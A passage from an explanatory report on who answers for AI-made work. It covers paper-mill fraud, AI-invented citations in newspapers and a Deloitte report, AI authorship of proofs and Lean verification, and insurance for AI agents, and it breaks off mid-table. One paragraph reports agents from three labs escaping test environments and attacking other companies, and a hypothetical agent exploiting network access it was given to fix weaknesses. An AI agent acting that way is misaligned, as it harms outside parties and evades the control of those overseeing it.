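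Volunteers outside the company noticed the pattern. They found incoherent articles, long lists of irrelevant references and authors whose email addresses belonged to other institutions. One article used capital Ts as error bars, the marks that show uncertainty on a graph. Retraction Watch's *Wiley paused Hindawi special issues amid quality problems* (2023) describes another episode, in which a professor ran two special issues through a former student's email account. The nearly 300 articles in them were "mostly meaningless gobbledegook".

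Wiley began its own investigation with a single special issue and announced the retraction of 511 articles in September 2022. It then paused special issues, which cost it $9 million in revenue, and its shares fell by about 16 per cent on the day of the news in March 2023. Hindawi retracted more than 8,000 articles that year, more than all publishers together had retracted in any earlier year, according to Retraction Watch's *Hindawi reveals process for retracting more than 8,000 paper mill articles* (2023). Wiley expected to lose $35 million to $40 million in revenue over its financial year, or at most about $5,000 for each article retracted in 2023.

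In December 2023 Wiley announced that it would drop the Hindawi name and move Hindawi's journals into its own list of about 2,000 (Retraction Watch, *Wiley to stop using Hindawi name amid 18 million revenue decline*, 2023). A company that can retire a damaged name loses less than the theory of reputation assumes. But Wiley's own name is now on the surviving journals, so another scandal would affect a much larger business. The episode also frightened competitors. Lumb (2024), co-founder of the research-integrity company Signals, wrote that many publishers had begun to investigate their journals and set up integrity teams.

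Most of these fraudulent articles date from before late 2022, when ChatGPT made fluent machine-written text widely available. The volunteers often caught them because the text made no sense. An agent can now write an article that reads well, so the same fraud would take less work and be harder to spot. A publisher that charges by the article would receive its fee whether or not the article was fraudulent.

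### Names on AI's work

In May 2025 the *Chicago Sun-Times* printed a summer reading list of 15 books, ten of which did not exist. A freelance writer had compiled the list with AI and not checked it. King Features included it in a special section that it sold to newspapers. The *Sun-Times* printed the section without newsroom review and without telling readers that it came from outside the paper. The *Philadelphia Inquirer* also printed it.

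Readers exposed the invented titles within days. King Features stopped working with the writer, and the *Sun-Times* apologised and promised not to charge subscribers for the section. The writer, the syndicate and the newspaper could each have looked up the 15 titles in a few minutes, but the syndicate relied on the writer and the newspaper relied on the syndicate. Adding more names to a piece of work does not add checks if each party assumes the previous one has already checked it.

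The accounting and consulting firm Deloitte made a costlier mistake that year in a report for Australia's employment department. The department paid about A$440,000 for the report, a review of the computer system that penalises welfare recipients who miss their obligations, and published it in July 2025. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, then noticed references to works that did not exist, including a book attributed to one of his colleagues. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. In October, Deloitte issued a corrected version, which disclosed that it had used an OpenAI model, and agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The department said the findings and recommendations still held.

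Deloitte lost money because it had a contract with a client who could ask for a partial refund. The newspaper's readers and the welfare recipients whom the Deloitte report concerned could claim little. In both cases, an outsider who knew the subject caught the error. Rudge recognised a colleague's name, and an invented book by an obscure author might have gone unnoticed for much longer. Lawyers who sign AI-written court filings face closer checking, since the opposing side has every reason to look up the cases they cite.

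With fiction, the question may be who wrote the book rather than whether it is accurate. In March 2026 the publisher Hachette cancelled the American edition of a horror novel, *Shy Girl*, and withdrew the British one over suspicions, raised by readers online, that AI had generated parts of it. The author denied writing with AI and said that an acquaintance who edited an earlier, self-published version had used it. Hachette asks its authors to disclose their use of AI, but this depends on what the author knows and is willing to admit. A publisher cannot look up who wrote a sentence the way it can look up a footnote, and software that claims to detect AI text misses some of it and wrongly flags some human writing. A publisher that promises human writing is therefore vouching for something it cannot fully check.

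### Why an AI cannot be an author

Scientific journals hold human authors responsible for everything in an article, including text written by AI. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose rules many journals follow, decided in 2023 that journals should not list chatbots as authors, because a chatbot cannot take responsibility for the accuracy, integrity and originality of the work. The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises publishers in all fields, gave the same reason and added that an AI tool is not a legal entity, so it cannot declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright agreements. People may use AI if they say how they used it.

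Some researchers apply the rule in detail. *Construction of the 2D non-Abelian Yang-Mills-Higgs measure via stochastic quantisation* (2026) lists seven intermediate results that two OpenAI models proved, and its human authors state that they reviewed each one before using it. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) credits Claude with extracting its raw material and GPT-6 with helping to review the mathematics, while its author accepts responsibility for the methods, interpretation and final text.

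The rule guarantees that someone is accountable for an article, but it does not show that they checked it. A scientist who signs an AI-written article without reading it satisfies the rule until someone finds a mistake. The rule also applies only to those who want to publish in a journal, and AI companies can post results themselves.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts that named only "OpenAI" as author. They came from an internal model that had attempted about 4,000 problems, and about half of the manuscripts were unverified at release, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026). Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician writing in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), called it highly unusual for a company to be the author of a mathematical article. OpenAI withdrew three the next day because of a sign error.

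A company meets the journals' objection better than a chatbot does, since it has a reputation to protect and courts can hold it liable. But readers can't tell from a company's name which of its employees, if any, understood the argument. In December 2026 Anthropic went further and posted a five-page mathematical paper under the name of its model, Claude. If the paper is wrong, Anthropic bears the embarrassment, just as Air Canada was held responsible for its chatbot's mistake. A journal that applies the authorship rule could not publish it under Claude's name alone.

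### What a computer can settle about a proof

Mathematics is the best example of work that needs no trusted name, because a computer can check a proof. Mathematicians write the theorem and its proof as code in a language such as Lean, and a small program confirms that each step follows from the ones before. If the program accepts the code, the proof is valid, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

Lean checks a proof, but it does not check whether the code states the theorem that people care about. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who has long promoted Lean, gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem holds that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is 3 or more. An obvious way to write this in Lean is wrong, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. That mistake is harmless because no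 proof of the false statement will pass. A statement that is true but weaker than the famous one is dangerous, because a proof of it will pass and a reader who sees only that Lean accepted the code may believe that the famous problem is solved.

Of the 290 results in OpenAI's release that came with Lean code, Buzzard counted about 38 in which the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper is about Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question from 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered the main theorems, and these cases do not show that the papers are wrong, but "comes with a computer-checked proof" can mean much less than a buyer would assume.

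Checking a statement can itself be hard. Another company, Axiom, has formalised the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest proofs in mathematics. Its statement relies on definitions in about 5,600 lines of AI-written code, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked them carefully.

The most prominent test of human judgement so far concerned Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that the theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions, which is half of a Millennium Prize problem. A committee of five physicists and mathematicians reviewed the proof before the public could see it. Its chair, David Gross, shared a Nobel prize for work on the strong force, and another member, Arthur Jaffe, co-wrote the official description of the prize problem. Douglas and colleagues said publicly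 on 3 November that they were checking whether the definitions and problem statement matched the standard ones, and whether the formal proof matched the written one.

The committee accepted the proof. In their statement of 25 November, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), Douglas, Gross and colleagues wrote that a computer settles whether such a proof is valid, and that the hard question is whether "the theorem proved is the one announced". OpenAI's first formal statement was slightly too weak to establish that the theory it constructed was Yang–Mills theory. A computer check would not have caught this, because it only tests whether the proof is valid for the statement given. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them.

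The committee had its own trust problem, because for weeks nobody else could inspect the material. Mathematicians complained (Lausson, 2026, *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète*), and the 1,147-page written version came out later than the code. In its November statement, the committee defended a short delay for checking but conceded that a group should not set the policy it applies. It released everything else it held, marked each item as unassessed and stated that release was not an endorsement. Certifiers need to be equally clear about what they have not approved if their approval is to be meaningful.

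Anthropic published a paper under Claude's name about operators, which are rules that move the points of a space. Mathematicians wanted to know whether every bounded operator on a Hilbert space, a kind of infinite-dimensional space, must leave some smaller closed part of that space unchanged. Claude constructed one that does not. In the 1980s, mathematicians had already found such operators on the broader class of Banach spaces, so the result is new only if the proof concerns Hilbert spaces. Go Check Yourself, a small website, checked this independently. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) confirmed that the code concerns Hilbert spaces and ran the proof through three separate checking programs. It also removed the word "closed" from the statement, and the proof then failed, as it should.

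The website has little reputation to lose, but that hardly matters because it published its method and others can repeat the check. Very long proofs are harder for others to check. Buzzard's computer ran out of memory on Anthropic's 13-million-line formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem, and he finished only after Anthropic let him use a 96-core machine. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude in November 2026 reportedly runs to about 17 million lines, with a short explanatory note.

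DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, object to the whole approach. They argue that a theorem earns belief only after people have read, criticised and absorbed it, and that OpenAI's release uses up the limited attention this requires. This is too pessimistic about truth, because a correctly stated theorem with a checked proof is true even if nobody understands it. Their point about attention is stronger. Cole (2026) reported in *Millennium Prize Problems Status Update* that Martin Vechev's group at ETH Zurich found many AI papers in which the written argument and the code use different reasoning. Leonardo de Moura, who helped create Lean, considers this less serious than a wrongly stated problem, but a person who studies such a paper may still learn an argument that nobody has checked.

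No program can decide who deserves the credit. The Yang–Mills committee found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work its construction relies on. A month before that announcement, mathematicians had accused the company of trying to "steal their thunder" on another hard problem, according to Palazzolo's *OpenAI Is Close To Solving Another Millennium Prize Math Problem*. Trombetti (2026), in *ProofForum*, asks how to divide the credit for an AI proof between the model and the person who chose the problem, wrote the prompts and selected the final argument. He proposes a public forum where mathematicians examine, correct and attribute such results. Money can depend on the answer, since the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each Millennium problem. Its 2018 rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians before it considers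 an award.

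## When have insurers made the things they cover safer?

Putnam, the publisher of the mushroom encyclopedia, owed nothing to the two readers who needed new livers, whereas an insurer covering their injuries would have received the hospital bills. This is the main difference between a publisher's stake and that of an underwriter, the person or firm that decides which risks to insure and at what price. Customers report their own losses when they claim, so an underwriter does not depend on an outsider to notice a skipped check. In the honesty condition, *p* is close to 1 for every loss that the policy covers.

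However, an insurer has a stake only in the kinds of loss its policy covers, up to a limit. Liability insurance pays what the customer owes to other people, so the insurer pays nothing if the victims have no legal claim. For that reason, the Institute for Law & AI argues in its comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) that insurance is unlikely to make AI companies pay for the harm they cause unless the law holds them liable. An insurer can also profit from dangerous customers by charging them more. It gains from making them safer only if prevention costs less than the claims it avoids and the insurer keeps enough of the savings.

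### Moral hazard and the tools against it

People with insurance have less reason to be careful because someone else will bear the loss, a problem economists call moral hazard. Suppose a company's AI agent has a 5 per cent chance each year of causing a $1 million loss. A safeguard costing $20,000 a year would cut the chance to 2 per cent, and the average yearly loss from $50,000 to $20,000. The safeguard is worth having because it saves $30,000 a year, more than it costs. The table shows whether the company would buy it if it looked only at its own average costs.

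| The company's position | Yearly saving from the safeguard | Does it buy? |
|---|---|---|
| No insurance, and enough money to pay for the loss | $30,000 | Yes |
| Full insurance at a fixed premium | Nothing | No |
| Insurance at a fixed premium, but the company pays the first $100,000 | $3,000 | No |
| Full insurance, with $30,000 off the premium if an inspector confirms the safeguard | $30,000, less the cost of inspection | Yes, if the inspection costs under $10,000 |
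| No insurance, and only $400,000 to its name | $12,000 | No |

The $100,000 in the third row is a deductible, the part of each loss that the customer pays. It would have to reach about $667,000 before the safeguard paid for itself, which would leave the company with little insurance. A risk-based premium, which falls when the customer takes care, works better because it passes on the whole saving, but the insurer has to find out which customers are careful. An $8,000 inspection leaves the company $2,000 better off with the safeguard, while a $15,000 inspection costs more than the company would gain. The same inspection would be worthwhile on a policy ten times as large, so insurers tend to inspect big customers and rely on forms for small ones.

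Insurers also set conditions, such as a working sprinkler system, and can refuse to pay a customer who breaks them or lies on the application. In a shorter version of *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012) for the Cato Institute, the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue explain that this costs insurers little because they can take most answers on trust and look closely only at the applications of customers who later make a claim.

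The crudest way for insurers to make things safer is to refuse to cover dangerous ones, which works only when owners can't easily find another insurer or do without insurance. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by Trout, Dattani and Kvist, cites as a precedent for AI the fire insurer that Benjamin Franklin helped to found in Philadelphia in 1752. In 1781 that insurer stopped covering houses with trees in front, because the trees got in the way of firefighters. Three years later, owners who wanted to keep their trees founded a rival that insured such houses for a higher premium. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) describes American insurers as "regulating by withdrawal" from AI, which may discourage its use but doesn't give anyone a standard to meet.

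### Ships, boilers, wires and anaesthetics

Marine underwriters in eighteenth-century London met at Edward Lloyd's coffee house, where they insured ships that many of them had never seen. In 1760 a group of customers formed a society to hire surveyors and share their findings. Its early registers graded each hull with a vowel from A to U and its equipment as good, middling or bad. Numbers later replaced the words, which is where the expression "A1" comes from. The society became Lloyd's Register, which is separate from the insurance market Lloyd's of London.

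At first the register did more to help underwriters set prices than to make ships safer. The grades came to depend heavily on a ship's age and where it was built, so an owner gained little by keeping an old ship in good repair. Angry shipowners started a rival register in 1799, and the competition nearly ruined both. The two registers merged in 1834 under a committee of underwriters, merchants and shipowners, with new rules for building and surveying ships. An owner could now earn a good grade by following the rules. But owners paid for the surveys, so the surveyors came to depend financially on the people whose ships they graded.

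Insurers could prevent losses more directly with steam boilers. After a boiler explosion on the steamboat *Sultana* killed more than a thousand people in 1865, a group in Connecticut founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company in 1866. It sold inspection and insurance together, and for much of its history it spent more on inspections than on claims. Inspection suits boilers because a trained inspector can spot rust, scale and jammed safety valves long before they kill anyone, and these faults are cheap to fix.

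The company could protect only people near the boilers it insured. By one widely repeated count, North America had 1,300 or more boiler explosions a year around 1910. In 1905 an explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people. The state issued boiler rules in 1907, and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published a national code in 1915. Insurers had learned what made a boiler safe, but it took law to make uninsured owners apply those lessons.

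Testing an electric lamp or cable could make thousands of houses safer, including those insured by rivals of the company that paid for the test, so fire insurers shared the cost. In 1893, Boston underwriters sent an engineer, William Merrill, to Chicago to examine the electrical hazards of the World's Fair. He opened a testing laboratory there in 1894 with insurers' money, and it became Underwriters Laboratories in 1901. Manufacturers' fees later replaced the insurers' money. The laboratory never paid claims itself, so, like an ordinary certifier, it then stood to lose only its clients and its reputation.

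In medicine, insurers' most useful asset was their claims records. American anaesthetists paid high malpractice premiums in the early 1980s. In the mid-1980s, the American Society of Anesthesiologists began the Closed Claims Project, in which doctors read insurers' records of finished malpractice cases to learn what had gone wrong. In the project's 1990 analysis of 1,541 claims, breathing failures accounted for 522, about a third, and 85 per cent of those patients died or suffered brain damage. Devices that track the oxygen in a patient's blood and the carbon dioxide in the breath could have prevented many of these injuries.

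The society had already adopted monitoring standards in 1986, and it required blood-oxygen monitors from 1990. Anaesthesia became much safer over this period, but drugs and training were improving too, so the project accounts for only part of the improvement. Claims files also leave out the operations that went well, so they can show how patients come to harm but not how often. The lesson for makers of AI agents is that a record of failures is most useful when people who understand the work can read all of it, but competing insurers seldom share their files.

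### Twenty years of cyber insurance

Insurers began selling cover against computer attacks in the late 1990s. The business grew for about two decades even though underwriters had no good way to tell secure customers from insecure ones. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) explain why this insurance did little to reduce the danger.

Insurers usually checked a company's security with a long questionnaire, which often missed how the company had set up its defences. A firm could truthfully answer that it required a second proof of identity at login and still have left one administrator's account without it. Insurers that wanted a closer look feared losing the customer to a rival that asked for less. Insurers therefore set most premiums by a company's revenue or industry. A firm that improved its security often paid the same as before,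 like the company in the second row of the table.

Insurers also lacked the kind of records that had helped anaesthetists. American companies had to report breaches of personal data but few other attacks, and most kept those quiet to protect their reputations and avoid lawsuits. The insurers' own files had gaps, partly because the lawyers they supplied to customers after an attack sometimes did not want anyone to record which safeguards had been in place, in case the information came out in court. This limited the customer's liability but kept the insurer from learning which safeguards worked. In 2019 and 2020, claims for ransomware, in which attackers lock a victim's files and demand payment, rose so sharply that insurers doubled or tripled many premiums.

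Tech Policy Press gives a more favourable account, in which insurers' unease about a risk they could not assess in the 2010s helped make that second proof of identity standard. Both accounts can be right, because an insurer can demand one simple safeguard that helps nearly everyone without fine judgement, but needs such judgement to reward a customer for being careful in general.

Cyber insurers have been better at protecting themselves than at protecting their customers. In 2017 the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks caused insured losses of about $60 million and $3 billion, yet cyber insurers' claims came to only 32.4 per cent of their premiums that year. An insurer can keep claims that low by excluding the worst losses and charging enough to cover the rest, so its profits are poor evidence that its customers have become safer.

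### The dispute over regulation by insurance

Ben-Shahar and Logue believe that insurers can do some of a regulator's job, and sometimes do it better. A government inspector earns the same whether or not accidents fall, sees only a sample of what firms do, and often knows less than they do. An insurer loses money when it makes mistakes. If it discovers a cheap safeguard, it can require customers to adopt it, cut the premium by more than the safeguard costs, and take customers from its rivals. A regulator must usually decide whether to require everyone to adopt a measure, while an insurer can offer a discount and let each customer decide whether the measure is worthwhile.

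Ben-Shahar and Logue find examples in many trades. American car insurers have often cut premiums by 20 per cent for cars with a hidden device that helps police find them if they are stolen. Because thieves cannot tell which cars have the device, it also protects cars without it, so drivers on their own would buy too few. The industry lobbied for compulsory airbags and runs an institute that crash-tests cars. There is also direct evidence that workplaces became safer when insurers tied premiums for workers' injuries to each employer's record, especially at larger firms.

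Two other law professors, Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, think this case makes the wrong comparison. Insurance weakens the incentive to take care, and the insurer's discounts and inspections then restore some of it. In the table, the $30,000 discount only restores the incentive the company had without insurance, which Abraham and Schwarcz would call damage control. To show that insurers regulate, one would need evidence that people with insurance are more careful than they would have been without it.

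Abraham and Schwarcz also doubt that insurers have much reason to go further. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, reports their argument that an insurer may pay to make a customer safer, and a rival may then offer that customer a lower premium and take the business. Even a successful programme may then lose money. Other research supports their doubts. One study found strong evidence that car insurance makes drivers less careful, and another found that insurers who cover employers against discrimination claims mostly coach those employers on how to avoid lawsuits.

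Abraham and Schwarcz have the better test, which is whether insurance makes people safer than they would be with no insurance. Some of the most appealing evidence does not meet it. A recent American study found that drivers who let their insurer monitor them were already safer than average and became 30 per cent safer still, but the comparison was with driving under ordinary insurance, not with driving uninsured. The historical cases meet the test more easily where insurers produced something that no single owner would have paid for, such as a product test or a record of hundreds of accidents. Abraham and Schwarcz also accept that insurers specialising in one trade can reduce losses.

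### What insurance can correct

Cristian Trout accepts their test and asks when insurers pass it. Trout's paper lists the author's employer as the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that sells insurance for AI agents. The Centre for the Governance of AI and another non-profit group supported the research. The company did not pay for it but would benefit if governments adopted the idea.

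Trout starts with an imaginary firm that is rational, well informed and able to pay for any harm it does, in a country whose courts make it pay. Such a firm already takes the right amount of care, so insurance cannot improve its behaviour and may worsen it. Insurance can make firms safer only where something has already distorted their incentives.

The textbook problem is that a firm may be too poor to pay for the harm it could do, and so spend too little on preventing it. The company in the last row of the table can lose no more than $400,000. It skips a $20,000 safeguard that would cut the average yearly loss by $30,000, because $18,000 of that saving would go to its victims. Insurance with a risk-based premium would make the safeguard worth buying. But the company would not choose that insurance, because a fair premium is $50,000 a year and its own average loss is only $20,000, so the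 law has to require it. Studies of firms that could pollute land and water have found that poorer firms take less care and that compulsory insurance can help.

In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Trout argued that this would be the main problem with the companies that build the most advanced AI. The later paper tests the idea against a loss of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. On 2025 figures, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could all pay that much, though several start-ups probably could not. Trout also doubts that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash.

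Other distortions look more serious. Companies racing to build the strongest AI gain customers by fixing common faults, but gain little by preventing a disaster that may never happen. Safety research has high upfront costs, and competitors can copy the results. One company's disaster would also hurt the whole industry's reputation, so each has an incentive to rely on the others' caution. Start-up founders tend to be overconfident, and the company that most underestimates a danger may be the first to release the product. An insurer cares about claims rather than which company wins the race, and its premiums charge companies every year for the risk of a remote disaster.

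This reasoning applies mainly to rare, severe accidents that harm outsiders, because a company whose product often fails its own customers will lose them whether or not it has an insurer.

### What decides whether insurers correct it

Even where insurance could make things safer, the insurer has to make the effort. People in the industry told Trout that insurers give a disproportionate share of their attention to policies above about $100 million. Insurers that cover a single industry do better than general ones because they can employ specialists. American Nuclear Insurers, which covers only nuclear power, employs nuclear engineers and adjusts premiums to what they find at each plant. Mutual insurers, which their customers own, have the best record, since any loss they prevent leaves more money for those customers.

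Whether insurers make things safer also depends on the danger. Most of their tools fail when harm takes decades to appear. Workers breathed in asbestos in the 1950s and 1960s, for example, but the largest lawsuits came much later, when some of the firms that had bought the policies no longer existed. Past claims are also a poor guide to future ones when attackers change their methods, as computer criminals do.

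Having a single insurer can help or hurt safety. A monopoly keeps the benefit of its safety research, and a study of Swiss housing insurance found that monopoly insurers invest more in preventing losses. But if courts judge a firm by what is normal in its industry, a monopoly insurer may prefer that normal practice stay poor, because its customers would then win more cases. Trout therefore favours strict liability, under which a firm pays for the harm it causes even if it was as careful as its competitors. Strict liability also makes hiring lawyers to hide evidence less useful.

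### A narrow mandate and a mutual insurer

Trout proposes a law based on these conditions. It would apply only to the few developers of the most advanced AI, and only to named catastrophes, such as the failure of critical infrastructure or harm from biological weapons. Each developer would need perhaps $2 billion or more of cover from an insurer with a high rating for financial strength. The insurer could not be a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent company, because a captive would do little to restrain its owner.

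Trout contrasts this with a law that would require many firms to buy about $100 million of general AI cover. Insurers would compete to sell it cheaply, wait to see what claims came in and exclude catastrophes if they could. The largest companies would insure themselves. The law would mostly reach risks that customers and ordinary policies already deal with, though it might sound more ambitious.

Insurers told Trout that they might cover catastrophes up to a few hundred million dollars, for an annual premium of 6 to 10 per cent of the sum insured. Above $500 million, the market would probably fail. Trout would use this gap to push AI companies into forming their own mutual insurer. If they refused, the government would make commercial insurers jointly offer the cover at a higher price. The companies could lend the mutual their engineers, fund safety research together and vote on one another's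 conduct.

Nuclear power is the model case. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, American plant owners realised that one bad operator could ruin them all, so they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect and grade plants. Their mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, requires its customers to belong to the institute and uses the institute's inspections to set premiums. Trout concedes that the operators already had liability insurance from American Nuclear Insurers before the accident, so insurance alone did not prevent it.

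The comparison between nuclear and AI mutuals is weaker than it looks. The nuclear mutual mainly covers damage to its members' own plants and the income they lose during a shutdown, so they benefit directly from prevention. An AI mutual would cover harm to strangers, and its members might prefer a smaller premium to a stricter inspection. A shared reputation can also encourage companies to keep quiet about problems. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, embarrassing facts about both began to emerge, and other plant owners pressed them to settle. The institute's harshest sanction relied on the government. It once forced out a utility's chief executive by leaking damaging information to the federal regulator, which can revoke a plant's licence. Without such a regulator, a mutual owned by AI companies would be easier for them to capture.

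### The objection from cyber insurance

Trout's paper answers one published a few months earlier by Schwarcz and Wolff, who expect AI insurance to repeat the troubles of cyber insurance, perhaps in a worse form. Most companies do not have to report an agent's errors, and a victim may never learn that AI played a part. Few insurers employ people who could examine an AI system in depth, and experts disagree on which safeguards work. Many firms rely on the same few models, so one fault could produce more claims at once than insurers can pay. Schwarcz and Wolff predict that under those conditions insurers will help customers avoid lawsuits but do little to prevent harm. They make an exception for driverless cars, whose crashes are public and frequent enough to yield useful statistics.

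Schwarcz and Wolff would rather require companies to report risks and accidents, as California began to do with a law passed in September 2025. Companies and regulators could then learn which precautions work, and insurers would have data to base prices on. They argue that governments waited some twenty years too long to require such reports of cyberattacks because governments assumed that insurers would collect the data.

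Trout replies that a government agency would know just as little, and that an insurer can demand a particular safeguard without being able to price the risk exactly. Even a crude premium that rises with a company's size would make it pay something towards a future disaster, and so might slow a reckless expansion. This benefit differs from Trout's main claim, because a premium based on size gives a company a reason to do less but no reason to work more safely. The two proposals also complement each other, because accident reports would give a mutual the evidence that cyber insurers never had.

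Trout expects insurance to do less about the everyday errors of AI agents, since customers tend to leave a seller whose product keeps failing. The exception is work whose quality buyers can't judge, which includes much of what agents produce. Buyers of such work can learn something about the seller from an insurer's willingness to cover its errors, as long as the premium and conditions depend on a real inspection. If they depend on the seller's revenue and a form, buyers learn only that the seller has paid for a policy.

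## Will insurers pay when an AI agent goes wrong, and can they price the risk?

Suppose a company's AI agent promises several hundred customers a refund that the company never meant to offer, and the customers sue. The company probably has insurance against lawsuits, but the policy may not mention AI. If it doesn't, payment depends on wording that the insurer's lawyers wrote with employees and ordinary software in mind.

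Insurers call this silent cover. An older policy neither names AI losses nor excludes them, so the insurer may have to pay for them without having charged for the risk. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues report in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) that over 90 per cent of insurers' exposure to AI agents was silent as of March 2026. The figure comes from the insurance broker Aon, which employs three of the co-authors. The lead author, Cristian Trout, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which certifies agents, sells insurance for them, and gains if readers distrust their older policies. Other co-authors work for insurers, universities and AI developers and do not necessarily endorse every claim.

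### Which older policy pays

Errors by AI systems can fall under different insurance policies. According to the law firm Jones Day (2026), discrimination by an AI hiring tool may belong under a policy for employment claims, and a self-driving car's accident under general liability. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) add in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* that an invented legal citation looks like professional negligence, while a faked video of an executive looks like fraud. A company that holds only some of these policies may have a loss that falls under one it did not buy.

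Harm caused by an AI agent may not fit the definitions in cyber policies, most of which pay for a security event such as a break-in. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) describes a company that gives an agent access to its network to fix weaknesses. The agent exploits one of them and exposes private data. The company has suffered a breach, but no hacker attacked it and the agent had permission to be on the network.

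That example became less hypothetical in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their agents had escaped test environments and attacked other companies. Nobody reported damage, but insurers began to review their policy wording. Most cyber insurers are clarifying that existing cover applies when AI is involved. QBE, for example, still pays if an AI error leads to a conventional cyber incident. But some insurers may not treat a costly decision by an agent that worked as designed as a cyber event. Under that interpretation, the Air Canada chatbot case would not have qualified, because nobody had broken into anything.

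The uncertainty can hurt either party. The law firm Ropes & Gray notes that a business may count on cover that its insurer later disputes, or may assume it has none and never claim money it was owed. Insurers may also be too relaxed about how well their customers manage AI risk. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of the underwriters at Lloyd's of London thought their customers managed it adequately, and another in which only one in five businesses reported a mature system for governing agents. Careful underwriters may have picked better customers, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

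### Exclusions

Many insurers are removing the ambiguity by refusing to cover AI. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard forms for American insurers, introduced generative AI exclusions that insurers can attach to general liability policies. These policies cover businesses against everyday claims of injury, property damage and defamation. Shumaker's *The New AI Coverage Fight* identifies three exclusion forms, one of them for harm caused by a company's products.

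The forms define generative AI as a system that learns from data and can create "content or responses". This includes both a chatbot that only answers questions and an agent that moves money, though the agent can do far more harm. The exclusions apply to losses "arising out of" AI, so the link between the AI and the harm can be loose. For example, an agent might put the wrong address on a roofing firm's work order, and the roofer might then drop a ladder on a stranger's car. The exclusion could apply because the agent's mistake sent the roofer there. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects disputes over the new exclusions.

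Some insurers have written broader forms of their own. W. R. Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance have filed AI exclusions, and American regulators have approved over 80 per cent of such filings, according to Trout and colleagues. AIG and Great American have also asked to limit what they pay for AI claims. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported in November that exclusions were spreading through both general liability policies and policies covering professional mistakes.

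Because most business policies last a year, a company can lose its cover for AI at renewal without noticing. Risk Management Magazine's *Protecting Your Organization from AI Insurance Exclusions* (2026) advises readers to search their renewals for phrases such as "autonomous decision-making". In *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026), Erin Kenneally says that insurers are excluding AI from policies faster than they are adding it, and that most companies have not bought AI-specific cover. Kenneally's company benefits from this concern because it sells underwriters the evidence they would need to price AI, but the law firm Fenwick also finds that insurers exclude AI more often than they explicitly cover it.

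When insurers exclude a risk from existing policies, a separate market for covering it can develop. According to Shumaker, a business hit by a cyberattack ten years ago was most likely to find cover in its general liability policy, but would now look to a cyber policy. Munich Re's head of AI insurance predicts the same "repurchase demand" for AI, with companies paying separately for protection that their old policies included by accident.

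### The policies that name AI

A few insurers and start-ups already sell that protection. In February 2026 ElevenLabs, whose software lets businesses run AI agents that talk to customers by voice, announced the first policy tied to AIUC's certificate, AIUC-1. It said businesses could now insure against an agent giving a customer wrong information. TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), a summary of an interview with AIUC's chief executive, says the policy covers financial loss from invented answers and leaked data. The ElevenLabs announcement does not state the insurer, limit, price or exclusions, so customers cannot tell from it how much protection the policy gives.

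Munich Re, one of the largest companies that insure other insurers, has since 2018 sold a cover called aiSure that pays when an AI system performs worse than promised, including when its accuracy declines because the world no longer resembles its training data. Munich Re's subsidiary HSB began selling AI liability cover to small American firms in March 2026, according to InsureYourAgent, an anonymous website.

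Armilla, a start-up that sells policies on behalf of insurers at Lloyd's, offers a performance guarantee for companies that sell AI and a liability policy for companies that use it (GARP, 2025). Armilla AI (2026) announced limits of up to $25 million for each organisation and said the policy covered autonomous agents.

Testudo, another start-up backed by Lloyd's insurers, covers companies that use generative AI bought from someone else. It will not yet insure the developers and vendors that sell AI as a service, according to Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. The only published figure for its limit, $9.25 million, comes from AgentInsured, an anonymous website. Harbor, a San Francisco start-up, raised $10 million in October 2026. It plans to monitor a company's agents, block bad decisions before they take effect, and back the remaining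 risk with its own money, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026).

The table shows what each seller has made public. "Not stated" means the announcements and reports named above do not give the term.

| Policy | What it covers | Limit | Known exclusions or conditions | Who pays the claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
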